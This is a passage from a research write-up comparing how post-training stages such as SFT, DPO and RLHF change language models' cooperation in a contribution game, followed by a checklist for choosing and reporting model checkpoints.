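**Base models that almost always cooperate.** The base models of SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 contributed more than 98% of the time in the contribution game, whatever the payoff. They may have been choosing an action by its label or position, as Liu and colleagues' base models did, rather than responding to the game. A model that contributes nearly every time can't show much effect of history, so the later stages look worse by comparison. Without those three series, the extra fall at SFT averages 4.6 points, and one of the four remaining series shows the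 opposite pattern.

"Aligned" covers DPO, RLHF and GRPO here, and results differ even between series labeled with the same method. DPO weakened the effect of history by 4.6 points in Olmo 3 and strengthened it by 6.9 in Tülu 3. RLHF left the effect almost unchanged in InternLM2 and strengthened it by 8.8 points in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade.

The measured effect also depends on which later checkpoint is treated as the "aligned" model. Nemotron-Cascade went through four more reinforcement-learning stages after RLHF, on instruction-following, mathematics, code and software repair. On a slightly different set of payoffs, the longer history lowered cooperation by 19.9 points in the checkpoint taken after RLHF, 11.7 in the one after the next stage and 10.4 in the final release. Using the final release instead of the RLHF checkpoint would have roughly halved the effect for this series.

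Studies can address these differences by reporting each series' result alongside its training objective, the source of its preference judgements and the position of preference tuning in the training sequence. An average over "aligned" models can help show whether post-training as a whole tends to have an effect, but it is weak evidence about preference tuning in particular.

### Choosing and reporting checkpoints

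1. Choose the series to suit the question. Claims about human approval need human comparisons, and tracing a behaviour to training examples needs public data.
2. Confirm each checkpoint's parent from its model card or training configuration, and give the exact names of the releases.
3. Describe each stage by what happened in it, such as "DPO on GPT-4o's ratings", with the amount of data and the learning rate.
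4. Make SFT against preference-tuned the main comparison for questions about preferences. Use unmerged checkpoints where they exist.
5. Test base models in plain text and in the chat template, and look for signs that they ignore the question, such as always picking the first option.
6. Report reply length, and ask raters to guess which checkpoint they are reading.
7. Average within each series before averaging across them, print every series' result, and count how many separate teams did the post-training.
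8. If the conclusion depends on one ingredient, retrain from the earlier checkpoint with only that ingredient changed, alongside a control run on the original recipe.
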